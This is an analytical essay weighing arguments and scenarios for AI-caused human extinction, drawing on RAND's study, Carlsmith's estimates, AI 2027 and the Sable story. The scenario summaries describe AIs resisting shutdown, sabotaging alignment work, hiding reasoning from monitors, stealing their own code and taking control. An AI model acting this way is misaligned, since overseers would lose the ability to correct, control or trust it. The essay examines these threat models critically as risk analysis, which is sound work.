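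Even Leela loses when the handicap is large enough, because it needs enough pieces to make use of its skill. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight, and Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to finish ahead over 30 fast games. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the best fast players in the world, won 20 to 14. With a larger handicap, even a beginner can win. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played only about fifteen ordinary games of chess beat Leela after about nine attempts when it was missing both bishops and both knights. The commenter explains that once Leela had only a couple of pieces left, there were so few possible moves that a beginner could check each one for danger.

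A superintelligence confined to one computer, which people watch and can switch off, might be like a player with almost no pieces. The dispute is whether it would still be in that position when the fight began. One reader told titotal that no superintelligence would let humans find out there was a fight until it had already guaranteed victory. That would be like collecting pieces before the opponent knows there is a game. But people noticed the attack on Hugging Face, and a superintelligence would have to collect its pieces without making a mistake that people noticed, as would every less capable AI that tried earlier.

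### Intelligence and power

Chess pieces also do what their player wants at once. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, argued in September 2026 that the world is nothing like this. His column *How would AI kill all humans?*, which CNA ran, ranks five extinction scenarios. In one, Bostrom's thought experiment, a superintelligence told to produce paperclips turns all available matter into them, including people. Walsh says the scenario "confuses intelligence with power". The AI would need planning permission for its paperclip factories, he says, and if it got permission, the public would protest, interest groups would go to court and activists would block the bulldozers. He thinks such obstacles stop even very intelligent people from imposing their will on everyone else, and points to the growing resistance to data centres.

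Walsh is right that being clever doesn't get a factory built. But planning law only restrains those who obey it or whom the authorities can punish, so his examples fit an AI that works openly while governments are still in charge. They apply less to one that hides its plans or has already taken control. Data centres are also an awkward example for him, because companies have kept building them despite the opposition.

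Physical delays are harder to get around than laws, because breaking the law doesn't avoid them. Concrete takes time to set and cells take time to grow. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, 90 of them spent thinking and 10 waiting for an experiment to finish. An AI that thinks infinitely fast still needs 10 days, so it is only ten times faster. It can shorten the wait by designing a better experiment or running several at once, but it cannot learn the result by thinking harder.

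Yudkowsky has sometimes seemed to suggest that intelligence can discover a great deal from very little evidence. In 2008 he wrote that a superintelligence watching a webcam video of a falling apple would have thought of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. A reader commenting on Understanding AI cites this as an overstatement of what intelligence can do by itself. Three frames of a falling apple fit Newton's theory of gravity as well as Einstein's, and many others. Physicists needed observations of Mercury's orbit and of starlight bending near the sun to choose between the two. An AI with a thousand designs for a new machine would likewise have to build some of them to find out which ones worked.

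Chaos limits prediction even when the theory is known. In weather forecasting, tiny measurement errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, instruments a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about twenty days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Societies may be at least as hard to forecast, which is a problem for any plan that depends on how millions of people will react next year. But a plan can also work by repeatedly measuring and correcting, as a thermostat does when it keeps a room at 20 degrees without predicting the weather. The thermostat only needs a heater strong enough for the coldest night, so Walsh's point about power still applies, but in a weaker form.

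Defenders have several answers to where an AI would get its power, and one is speed. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk, lists among the premises of the argument that computers can work tens of thousands of times faster than brains. At 10,000 times human speed, an AI would have 27 years of thinking time for each day its opponents had. Physical processes such as concrete setting would take as long as before, but governments are slow too, and much of the friction Walsh describes would also delay anyone trying to stop the AI.

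An AI could also copy itself in minutes if it had a computer to run the copy on, whereas raising and educating another human expert takes decades. The cleverest people don't run the world partly because each of them has one body and 24 hours in a day. A thousand copies of an AI could negotiate, write code and study the opposition at the same time. But they would all need chips and electricity, and people control the supply of both.

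The most important answer is that an AI would not have to do everything itself. It could persuade, pay or deceive people, and work through companies, courts and governments. An AI that wanted a factory could hire a lawyer to get planning permission and pay workers to build it without telling them its purpose. Leela's results in odds games support this a little, since it wins by modelling how people make mistakes. But people who suspect fraud can consult each other or refuse to cooperate, which chess players can't do during a game. The answer therefore holds only if the AI is persuasive enough to keep its helpers and avoid alarming everyone else for as long as the plan takes.

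### Small forces that beat large ones

Small groups have sometimes taken control of much larger societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. These conquests look like real-world versions of chess games won by the side that started without its queen, and they show that counting people and resources is a poor way to predict the winner.

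The Spaniards had a lot of help. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then spread through the city and killed many people, including the new emperor. When Cortés returned to besiege the city, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards but tens of thousands of local allies, mostly Tlaxcalans and other peoples who hated Aztec rule. Pizarro reached the Inca empire just after a civil war between Atahualpa and his half-brother, which had broken out when their father died, probably of a European disease. Local peoples joined Pizarro too. Even so, an independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572.

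Disease weakens the comparison, because the Spanish didn't plan or understand it. It was luck, so it shouldn't count as evidence of what intelligence can do. (Whether an AI could cause an epidemic on purpose is a separate matter.) The comparison is stronger when it comes to local allies, since Cortés won largely by finding people who had their own reasons to fight his enemy and didn't foresee that they would also end up under Spanish rule. In 1644 a Ming general let the Manchu army through the Great Wall to help him defeat a rebellion, and the Manchus went on to rule China for more than 250 years. The British East India Company began as a trading business and came to govern much of India with an army of mainly Indian soldiers. An AI could find similar helpers among rival states and companies.

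Such cases are imperfect evidence about AI. The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the Aztecs, but they had steel, horses and ships, experience from earlier conquests in the Caribbean, and an empire across the sea that could send reinforcements. An AI would start with no equipment of its own. People also tend to remember the expeditions that succeeded, so a list of famous conquests shows that a small force can win but not how often. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with some 300 men and much the same advantages as Cortés, and only four of them survived.

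The conquered peoples also survived, though their numbers fell catastrophically. More than a million people in Mexico still speak Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. The conquerors wanted labourers and taxpayers, which an AI with its own machines might not want. So these cases support premise 4, the ability to take control, but give little support to premise 5.

### Multiplying steps and adding routes

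If nobody can be certain who would win, the argument has to rest on probabilities, and the result depends heavily on how people combine them. The probabilities of the steps in a single route multiply, as those of the five premises do. If a route needs seven steps, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, its probability is 0.8⁷, or about 0.21.

Defenders answer that there are many pathways, as in the earlier example of twenty. If each independently has a 3% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%, with five pathways and 78% with fifty.

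The total risk depends heavily on whether the routes are independent. If every route needs the same condition, such as an AI escaping human control for long enough to prepare, and that condition has a probability of 0.1, then no number of routes can lift the total above 0.1. If each of the same five routes has a 30% chance once the AI has escaped, each still has an overall chance of 3%, since 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, but together they give 0.1 × (1 − 0.7⁵), or about 8%. Fifty such routes give almost exactly 10%, so adding more would raise the risk by almost nothing.

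The best-known step-by-step estimate is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gave a probability to each of six claims about the period up to 2070, assuming the earlier claims were true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic position: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
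3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still seem attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some of the systems that people deploy seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered: 40%.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

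Multiplying the probabilities of the six claims gives about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Both figures are for existential catastrophe, which includes any permanent destruction of humanity's prospects, and none of the six claims is about anyone dying. His figure for extinction alone must be lower, unless he thought every such catastrophe would kill everyone.

Yudkowsky objects to estimates of this kind in general. He says they commit the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability and arrives at a tiny total. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. At 50% for each, Trump's chance was about 2%, and he won. That doesn't prove Silver wrong, since 2% events sometimes happen. But a candidate who has passed five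 stages is probably stronger than people had thought, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. Similarly, an AI that had deceived its makers and escaped would have shown abilities that should raise our estimate of its chance at the next stage. People who don't make that adjustment get too low an answer, as do those who never give a stage a probability as high as 98% or who leave out ways to skip a stage.

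A vivid scenario can also seem more likely than it is, and multiplying the probabilities of its steps is a way to correct that bias. The method doesn't always produce a low number, since six steps at 95% each give 74%. But it favours whichever outcome nobody has broken into steps. A defender could list seven things that must all go right for humans to survive, such as noticing the danger in time and agreeing on what to do, give each 80%, and conclude that we have a 21% chance of living. Anyone who accepts both this calculation and the one for extinction has put each outcome at 21%. The two should add up to 100%, so at least some of the 80% figures must be wrong.

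## The pathways that have been proposed

Nobody can sensibly estimate the probability of a step without knowing what the step is. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, have written five stories for people who ask "But how?". *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies any killing of humanity by who intended it: a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, an AI, or nobody.

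In their story about states, governments program "red lines" into fleets of military drones, and one automatic counterattack sets off another until a world war kills almost everyone. In the story about institutions, a robotics company fighting its own government releases a pathogen and withholds the vaccine as leverage, but the bargaining fails. In the story about individuals, terrorists rehearse their attack with AI systems in a simulated world. In the AI story, a social media system obtains the code of a more general AI. The two take over the internet, win a world war with the help of human allies, and keep the survivors comfortable until robots can run the economy. Then they use the humans as raw material. In the story where nobody intends to kill, machines dominate the economy so completely that solar panels replace farmland and people starve.

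The five categories cover every case, so they are useful for checking whether a safety plan has overlooked one, but they can't show that any of the cases could happen. Critch and Tsimerman use "omnicide" for the killing of all or almost all humans, so fewer of their stories end in extinction than the title suggests, and only the AI story clearly does. The terrorists' story leaves out the attack itself. The terrorists practise in a simulation until they have solved every problem, then carry out their plan, and most or all humans die. But the practice only helps if the simulation behaves like the real world, and the terrorists couldn't be sure of that without real-world tests.

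### RAND's three routes

The taxonomy mostly covers who would cause extinction and why. Michael Vermeer, the RAND researcher who calls extinction forecasts "prophecies", examined how it could happen in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 with Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Their starting hypothesis, which a single good counterexample would refute, was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

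Vermeer and colleagues chose nuclear war, disease and climate change, which people commonly regard as threats to the species. For each one, they worked out what it would take to kill everyone and what an AI would have to do. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they counted only the death of every human, and they asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They therefore examined the fourth and fifth of the five premises.

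The team thinks some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched every nuclear warhead in the world. Nine countries own just over 12,000 warheads, or one for every 12,000 square kilometres of land, an area slightly larger than Qatar. Exploding them over the places with the most fuel to burn would still produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few to irradiate all the usable farmland.

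An AI would also need some way to launch the weapons, and the team considered three. A government could put AI into its nuclear decision chain, an AI could deceive leaders with false intelligence or sensor readings, or it could break into the control systems. Gulf News quotes their finding that AI could not cause a nuclear launch "at present" because of strict safeguards, although connecting AI models to the decision chain could change that.

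Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, is also sceptical of a break-in. She told CNN that nuclear facilities are "air-gapped", meaning they aren't connected to the public internet. Somebody had to carry Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, inside on a USB drive, she said in the story on Scripps News. Toby Walsh uses the same example in his CNA column to make nearly the opposite point, since the worm did get in. To cross an air gap, an attacker needs help from a person inside, and an AI might find one. But Stuxnet broke centrifuges, which is very different from launching a missile. Deceiving a leader seems more dangerous, because an air gap doesn't protect against it.

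Herbert Lin of Stanford, who sits on the science and security board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, told CNN that "precious few" AI people know anything about nuclear weapons or even worry about them. He accepts that AI amplifies the risk of nuclear war, but says the danger still comes from the weapons themselves. If he is right, fewer warheads and slower launch procedures would help whether the mistake came from a machine or a president.

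The team took pathogens more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 830,000 of the world's 8.3 billion alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, a disease would have to spare no more than

5,000 / 8,300,000,000 ≈ 0.00006%

of humanity, so it would need to kill about 99.99994%. This assumes that it reaches everyone. If a disease killed every person it infected but missed one person in a thousand, 8.3 million would survive. Past a certain point, making a disease deadlier hardly matters, because the survivors are the people it never reached.

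According to Vermeer, somebody probably could design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and an AI could help spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening. The AI would have to reach them by other means while the people who maintained its power supply were dying. The RAND team could not determine whether this is a likely extinction risk or rule it out, according to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

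Eric Xing, the Carnegie Mellon professor with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI would get that far. He compares making a pathogen to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes everything collapse. He told CNN that drug design would be easy if such designs usually worked. He also notes that plans for chemical weapons are openly available, yet attacks are rare because governments control the supplies.

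Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of advanced AI, replied that an AI could get around the controls by deceiving somebody who already has a laboratory. Researchers already ask AI systems which experiments to run. Soares suggested that the AI might use an automated laboratory and need no human. Both suggestions concern access to a laboratory. They don't address Xing's point that the work usually fails, and each failure would give somebody another chance to notice.

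Walsh reports that Stanford researchers used an AI model to help make 16 new, working viruses. But he thinks it's "remarkably hard" to kill everyone with a virus, because viruses that spread easily tend to be less deadly, and the deadliest tend to kill people before they can infect others. He calls this a rule of biology, which is too strong, because smallpox spread easily and killed roughly three in ten of the people it infected, though that is still far below 99.99994%.

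The team also examined climate change and concluded that ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. The team estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The world makes more plastic than that every year. The team calls this scenario a "true extinction threat" and a possible falsification of its hypothesis, but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

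An AI might help keep the project secret, which would be very hard. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that somebody was apparently breaking the worldwide ban on one ozone-destroying gas, because emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than expected. Three hundred million tonnes is about 23,000 times that amount. Even if factories leaked only 0.1% while building a stockpile, 300,000 tonnes would escape. The AI would have to fool both the factory inspectors and the scientists who measure the air, or already have power over both groups.

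From the three routes, the team derived four things an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or the means to launch missiles;
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough;
4. the ability to keep operating without people, because it would still have to deal with survivors after society collapsed.

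The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any one were missing. The fourth is a long way off while AI depends on human labour. Soares told CNN that robots able to build power stations, factories and more robots would amount to "a new mechanical life form", but Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own target dates for selling a humanoid robot.

The nuclear findings support the hypothesis, the pathogen findings leave it open, and the findings on gases may refute it. The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis easy to defend, since a sceptic can find something inconclusive in any untried scenario. For a critic like Marcus, who asks for a mechanism, the study offers two possible mechanisms, both extremely difficult to carry out, but gives no probability for either. Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people would lose too many benefits. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals,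 restricting the gases, improving pandemic surveillance and funding AI safety research, most of which would be worthwhile even if no AI ever tried to harm us.

### Killing after taking control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, thinks the team made a critical mistake. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, it objects that the three researchers give no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods, and that they mostly judge each method by whether it could kill everyone by itself. The team's report does acknowledge that an attacker might combine methods, for example by using nuclear weapons on the survivors of a plague. The Observatory's main objection is that an AI could take control first, which requires far less killing, and cause extinction later "by any means and over any timespan".

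The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered. The bombing killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's population of nine million. A commenter on the post adds that an AI in control would be in no hurry, because it would have billions of years.

If this is right, the number of people who would survive any single catastrophe matters much less. A plague that left 830,000 people alive would not cause extinction by itself, but a lasting government of machines could spend centuries looking for the survivors. It might not need to kill anyone, because if it prevented all births, the last human would die within about 120 years.

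The Dutch case supports only part of the argument, though. The 0.01% figure covers the people who died in Rotterdam but not the army that made further resistance seem pointless, so it shows that a conqueror may need to kill few people, not that it needs little force. The occupation is better evidence, because control of the country's police, railways and population registers made mass murder much easier. The Germans murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews, most of them within little more than two years. Who died depended on what the occupiers wanted, and they did not try to exterminate the rest of the population. The Observatory recognises this when it writes that an AI in control could bring about extinction "if desired".

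So the reply weakens the objection that some people would always survive and makes premise 4, the ability to take control, more important. It leaves open how an AI would take control. The Observatory suggests that an AI could manipulate what people believe through the media, or rob banks and hire people to do whatever it needed, and admits that "this is all speculative". One reader asked for a concrete example of a strategy. The best-known attempts to give one are two long scenarios published in 2025.

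### *AI 2027* and Sable

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027* with Larsen and three others after about 25 tabletop exercises. When they published it, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for general AI to arrive, and they have since added a note saying they don't know exactly when it will. *AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its research. Its system Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue that research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. It cares about what humanity wants roughly as much as most people care about what insects want. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their alignment work, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind.

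In one of the two endings, the company carries on, and the American government lets the company's AI into the armed forces and policymaking, then uses it to build huge numbers of robots. For about three months, the AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels and leaves people alone. In mid-2030 it decides that people are in the way and releases biological weapons in major cities, killing most people within hours. Drones then kill the few survivors, such as preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines, according to the passage reproduced in Bmann Consulting's *Article*.

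An AI in that position would meet all four of the RAND team's requirements, and people would have given it the robots and the access to the armed forces voluntarily. The early steps are therefore fairly detailed, but the last ones are vague. Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't explain how the weapons could infect nearly everyone unnoticed, and they give only half a sentence to the killing of the survivors, which the RAND team found to be the hardest part. Nor do they explain why an AI that already runs the armed forces would need to kill people who are merely in the way. They admit they can only guess at such a system's strategy, but they thought a concrete guess was more useful than an abstract claim that it would find some way to win.

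Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives only one side the new powers. If technology advances that far in a few years, people should have much better defences against disease as well. He also wants individuals to have AI systems that are loyal to them. Kokotajlo answered in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* that in this ending nobody learns to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late. That is consistent with the scenario, but it means the killing depends on premise 2, the failure to give AI the right goals. If some people had powerful AI systems that were really loyal to them, a biological attack would be much less likely to succeed.

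Yudkowsky and Soares tell a different story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, overnight on 200,000 chips to solve mathematical problems. Sable starts thinking in a language the safety monitors can't follow. It realises that it could achieve more if it were free, and repeats certain thoughts while it works so that the next round of training will build them into every later copy. Companies then install those copies on their own networks. Sable steals its own code, finds 2,000 chips to run on, earns and steals money, befriends lonely people and sabotages rival AI projects.

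Sable then arranges for a researcher to release a virus that causes cancer. It still needs some people alive to maintain its machines. Patients need individual treatments that Sable is best at designing, so the world devotes all its AI chips to running it. A tenth of humanity dies within six months, and robots replace the missing workers. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable learns how to redesign itself without changing its goals and becomes a superintelligence. It invents microscopic self-copying factories and covers the planet with power plants. Yudkowsky and Soares think Sable would probably kill the remaining people on purpose, but say these people might instead die as a side effect.

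This is close to what the Existential Risk Observatory describes, since the plague gives Sable control and extinction comes later. But the story doesn't explain how several important steps happen. Sable steals its code in "one of several possible" ways and gets its chips through some combination of theft, fraud and blackmail. The story also depends on Sable discovering how to improve itself safely. The microscopic factories take it about a week, which is hard to reconcile with the limits on experiments unless experiments at that scale are extremely fast, as Yudkowsky and Soares assume.

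Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that the people in the story are strangely careless. Galvanic does no real safety testing and ignores a model thinking in a language nobody understands. Intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's attacks, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. He finds this unrealistic even today, and still less plausible once AI has reached Sable's level. The attack on Hugging Face supports his objection, since investigators traced it to OpenAI's agents. He also points out that people could strengthen each obstacle Sable gets past, for example by securing biological laboratories or having other AI systems read its messages.

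Yudkowsky and Soares say that they are predicting only the ending of their story, not its details. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself and gone straight to superintelligence. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, they add that an AI that could not use existing laboratories would find another way, such as founding a religion or having robots build a secret laboratory. These alternatives have steps of their own, however, since a religion has to attract followers and a secret laboratory has to get its equipment from a seller.

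The story also depends on abilities that AI systems may not have yet. According to *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the video channel AI in Context changed the plot in its retelling partly because Sable has several capabilities that the most powerful models of the time lacked, such as reasoning entirely in numbers. The channel thought those capabilities could plausibly arrive within a few years.

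### Extinction as a side effect of industry

*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) quotes a statement from Soares' institute warning that a misaligned superintelligence could wipe people out "directly or as a side-effect of other operations". In the Sable story, the main side effect is heat. Almost all the energy that machines use eventually becomes heat, and the planet can lose that heat only by radiating it into space.

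Some arithmetic shows how much industry this would take. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. The Earth's surface is about 510 trillion square metres, so if the heat were spread evenly, it would come to

20 trillion W / 510 trillion m² ≈ 0.04 W/m².

Our waste heat averages about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which barely matters to the global climate because the Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. Ten doublings would multiply that waste heat by 1,024, to about 40 watts per square metre. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would double every 35 years, so ten doublings would take about 350 years. They would take only ten years if robots doubled the number of power plants every year.

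With an extra 40 watts arriving, the Earth would warm until it radiated 280 watts per square metre instead of 240. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, and the Earth now radiates as if it were a body at 255 kelvin, or −18°C. The new temperature would be

255 × (280/240)^(1/4) ≈ 265 kelvin,

which is 10 degrees warmer. The real warming would probably be much greater, because warm air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts per square metre and is expected to warm the world by around 3 degrees. Scaling that up gives 30 degrees for 40 watts, although the relationship may not hold so far outside anything scientists have observed. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated in 2010 that warming of 11 or 12 degrees would expose most of the places where people now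 live to heat and humidity that the human body cannot survive for long.

Forty watts would therefore make most of the planet uninhabitable without artificial cooling. A few people could perhaps survive in Antarctica, but an eleventh doubling would add another 40 watts.

The calculation assumes that the energy is new to the Earth's surface, as it would be from nuclear fusion or from sunlight collected in space. Ordinary solar panels add much less heat because they mostly use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, though covering all the farmland with them would starve people sooner than the heat would kill them. The calculation also assumes that the machines stay on Earth, that they send none of their heat directly into space, and that the high output lasts for years, since the oceans warm slowly. Most importantly, it assumes that the AI doesn't mind the heat. Computers run better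 when they are cool, so an AI might want a cool planet for reasons unrelated to us. In the Sable story, the AI boils the oceans to cool its power plants, which makes sense only if it prefers a short burst of energy to a cool planet.

This kind of extinction doesn't require an AI to have the objective of killing everyone, which is the first of the RAND team's four requirements. Vermeer writes that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, which is true of the three routes it studied, because killing the last survivors would take deliberate effort. But heating the whole planet would reach isolated communities without anyone looking for them. It would need an industry a thousand times larger than today's, and people would notice the warming long before it killed them. They would die out only if they couldn't stop it, so an AI would still need to take control first, unless people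 had already given control away.

### Losing power without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a pathway in which people give control away and nobody has to decide to kill anyone. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of this work because it is better and cheaper, those institutions have less reason to look after humans. A company that keeps human managers loses to one that doesn't, and a government that lives on taxes from automated companies has less to fear from its citizens.

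Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues present humanity's permanent loss of power as a catastrophe in itself. Extinction would require a further step. In the story by Critch and Tsimerman where nobody intends to kill, that step is the loss of farmland. Robots have gained legal rights and outnumber humans as workers and voters, so the people who protest have no money or votes to make anyone listen, and most of them die.

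The weak point of this story is how little energy it would take to feed everyone. A person needs about 2,500 kilocalories a day, or about 120 watts, so 8.3 billion people need one terawatt of food. That is 5% of the energy the world uses now and 0.005% of what it would use after ten doublings. Growing food on farms takes far more land than those percentages suggest, but an economy a thousand times larger than ours could make food in other ways. People would starve only if no human or machine with any power thought feeding them was worth a tiny fraction of the economy. Whether an AI would choose to spare people depends on its goals, and the story assumes without argument that it wouldn't.

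Low birth rates could also reduce the population without any starvation, although Critch and Tsimerman leave this out because they are writing about killing. If each generation were half the size of the one before, the population would take 21 generations, or about 600 years, to fall from 8.3 billion to fewer than 5,000. But families differ, and communities that kept having many children would become a larger share of the total, so the decline would probably stop long before the population reached zero.

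Gradual disempowerment could therefore leave people poor, dependent and far fewer in number without making them extinct. A farming village that the new economy had no use for could carry on as long as it kept its land and the climate stayed bearable. The last humans would die only if machines also took such land, or made the whole planet too hot to live on, after people had lost any means of preventing it.

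## What the comparison with chickens and other animals shows

Nobody has seen an AI attempt any of these pathways, so people who warn of extinction look for a precedent, usually how humans treat less intelligent animals. Geoffrey Hinton gave the best-known version after leaving Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. "This stuff will get smarter than us and take over," he told Time (2023). "And if you want to know what that feels like, ask a chicken." He has since repeated the comparison on CNN. According to Srugim's *אבי הבינה המלאכותית" מזהיר*, he said that if the gap between AI and people were as wide as the gap between people and chickens, it would be too late to ask how to stop an AI that wanted to be rid of us, and we would have to make sure beforehand that it didn't want to.

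Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, compared humanity's position with that of gorillas in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The ancestors of humans and gorillas separated about ten million years ago, humans became more intelligent, and the gorillas' future now depends on what humans do. You On AI's *Stuart Russell* summarizes his question as why we should fare any better than the gorillas if we create something much more intelligent than ourselves. Russell calls this the gorilla problem and defines it as whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. The problem is therefore about control, which a species can lose without dying out.

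Other versions use ants. Stephen Hawking pointed out in 2015 that someone building a hydroelectric dam may have nothing against ants and still flood an anthill. In other versions, the anthill is under a road or a skyscraper. elDiarioAR's *Nate Soares* quotes a line by Yudkowsky and Soares that a boot doesn't hate an ant, but doesn't consider it when making decisions either. In a 2026 interview, Soares extended the comparison to animals in general. He described an AI that gathers power, uses up vital resources and leaves the world uninhabitable for people. Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* quotes him calling this "treating humans like we treat any other animal". One of his interviewers said that she doesn't hate ants, but puts down poison when she finds one in her kitchen.

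The dam builder kills ants incidentally, whereas the interviewer wants them gone, but only from her kitchen. The phrase "any other animal" covers an even wider range of cases, because humans have bred some species by the billion and wiped out others.

### How an argument from analogy works

The comparison is an argument from analogy. Humans are much more intelligent than other animals, and the animals have done badly. The argument concludes that humans would also do badly alongside AI much more intelligent than they are.

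A long list of similarities isn't enough to make an argument from analogy sound. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid reasoned that the other planets might well have inhabitants, since they orbit the sun and get their light from it, as the Earth does, and some of them rotate and have moons. He was right about the similarities, but none of them guarantees liquid water. In the 1960s the philosopher of science Mary Hesse explained that such arguments need a causal connection, in the known case, between the shared feature and the outcome. Without one, there is no reason to expect the same outcome in the other case.

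Even a good analogy may only be a reason to run a test. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembles an electric spark. He knew that metal points attract sparks, so he guessed that they would also attract lightning and proposed an experiment. Experimenters in France ran it three years later and confirmed his guess. Nobody can safely run the equivalent experiment with a superintelligence, so the causal connection has to be checked in the animal cases.

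That connection has two parts. Intelligence, together with the tools and organisation it made possible, gave humans power over animals, and humans then used that power according to what they wanted. Humans have this power over almost every species large enough to see. But chickens, wolves, dodos and ants have had very different fates, even though humans are far more intelligent than all of them, so the gap in intelligence can't explain the differences.

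### Animals that people keep

People slaughter about 76 billion chickens a year, according to figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, or about nine for every person alive. Most chickens raised for meat die at around six weeks old, although a chicken can live for more than five years. Breeders have also changed the birds. When researchers at the University of Alberta gave the same feed to a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed, the newer birds weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks. Hatcheries kill billions of male chicks from egg-laying breeds each year because the males don't lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth feeding.

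Chickens are also the most numerous birds on Earth. Over 25 billion are alive at any time, while the house sparrow, perhaps the most common wild bird, numbers about 1.6 billion. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that domestic poultry contain about 5 million tonnes of carbon and wild birds about 2 million, which makes poultry roughly 70% of all birds by mass.

If an AI treated humans as humans treat chickens, there would be tens of billions of us. Chickens are good evidence that a species can lose all control over its life and suffer enormously as a result. The comparison counts against extinction, because people who want to eat chickens have good reason to keep breeding them. This doesn't contradict what Hinton told Time, since he was describing what it feels like when something smarter takes over.

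Rise for Animals, an animal rights group, takes the comparison with chickens literally and suggests that "human farming" may be more frightening than extinction. An AI would have reason to farm people only if they provided something it couldn't get more easily another way. People farm chickens because nobody has found a cheaper way to make chicken meat. A human worker takes almost two decades to raise, sleeps for a third of the day and needs food, so an AI with good robots would have little use for one. Humans would stay useful for longer if the AI's goals were about them, such as getting people to praise its answers.

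People also keep animals out of affection. There are between 700 million and a billion dogs, but only about a quarter of a million wolves, their wild relatives. Dogs and wolves can interbreed, and any difference in intelligence between them is tiny compared with the gap between either of them and us. But people wanted dogs for company and work. Wolves killed sheep, and farmers and hunters exterminated them in Britain, Ireland and nearly all of the United States outside Alaska.

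Even dogs live under conditions that people set. Breeders selected bulldogs for flat faces and big heads, so many bulldogs struggle to breathe, and vets deliver most of their puppies by caesarean section. In Exame's *Superinteligência fora de controle pode ser mais perigosa que arma nuclear* (2026), Soares says some AI researchers have suggested that rogue AIs might keep a few humans in a kind of zoo, or breed them as people bred dogs. In either case AI would have taken over without driving humans extinct, but Soares doesn't think either is especially likely.

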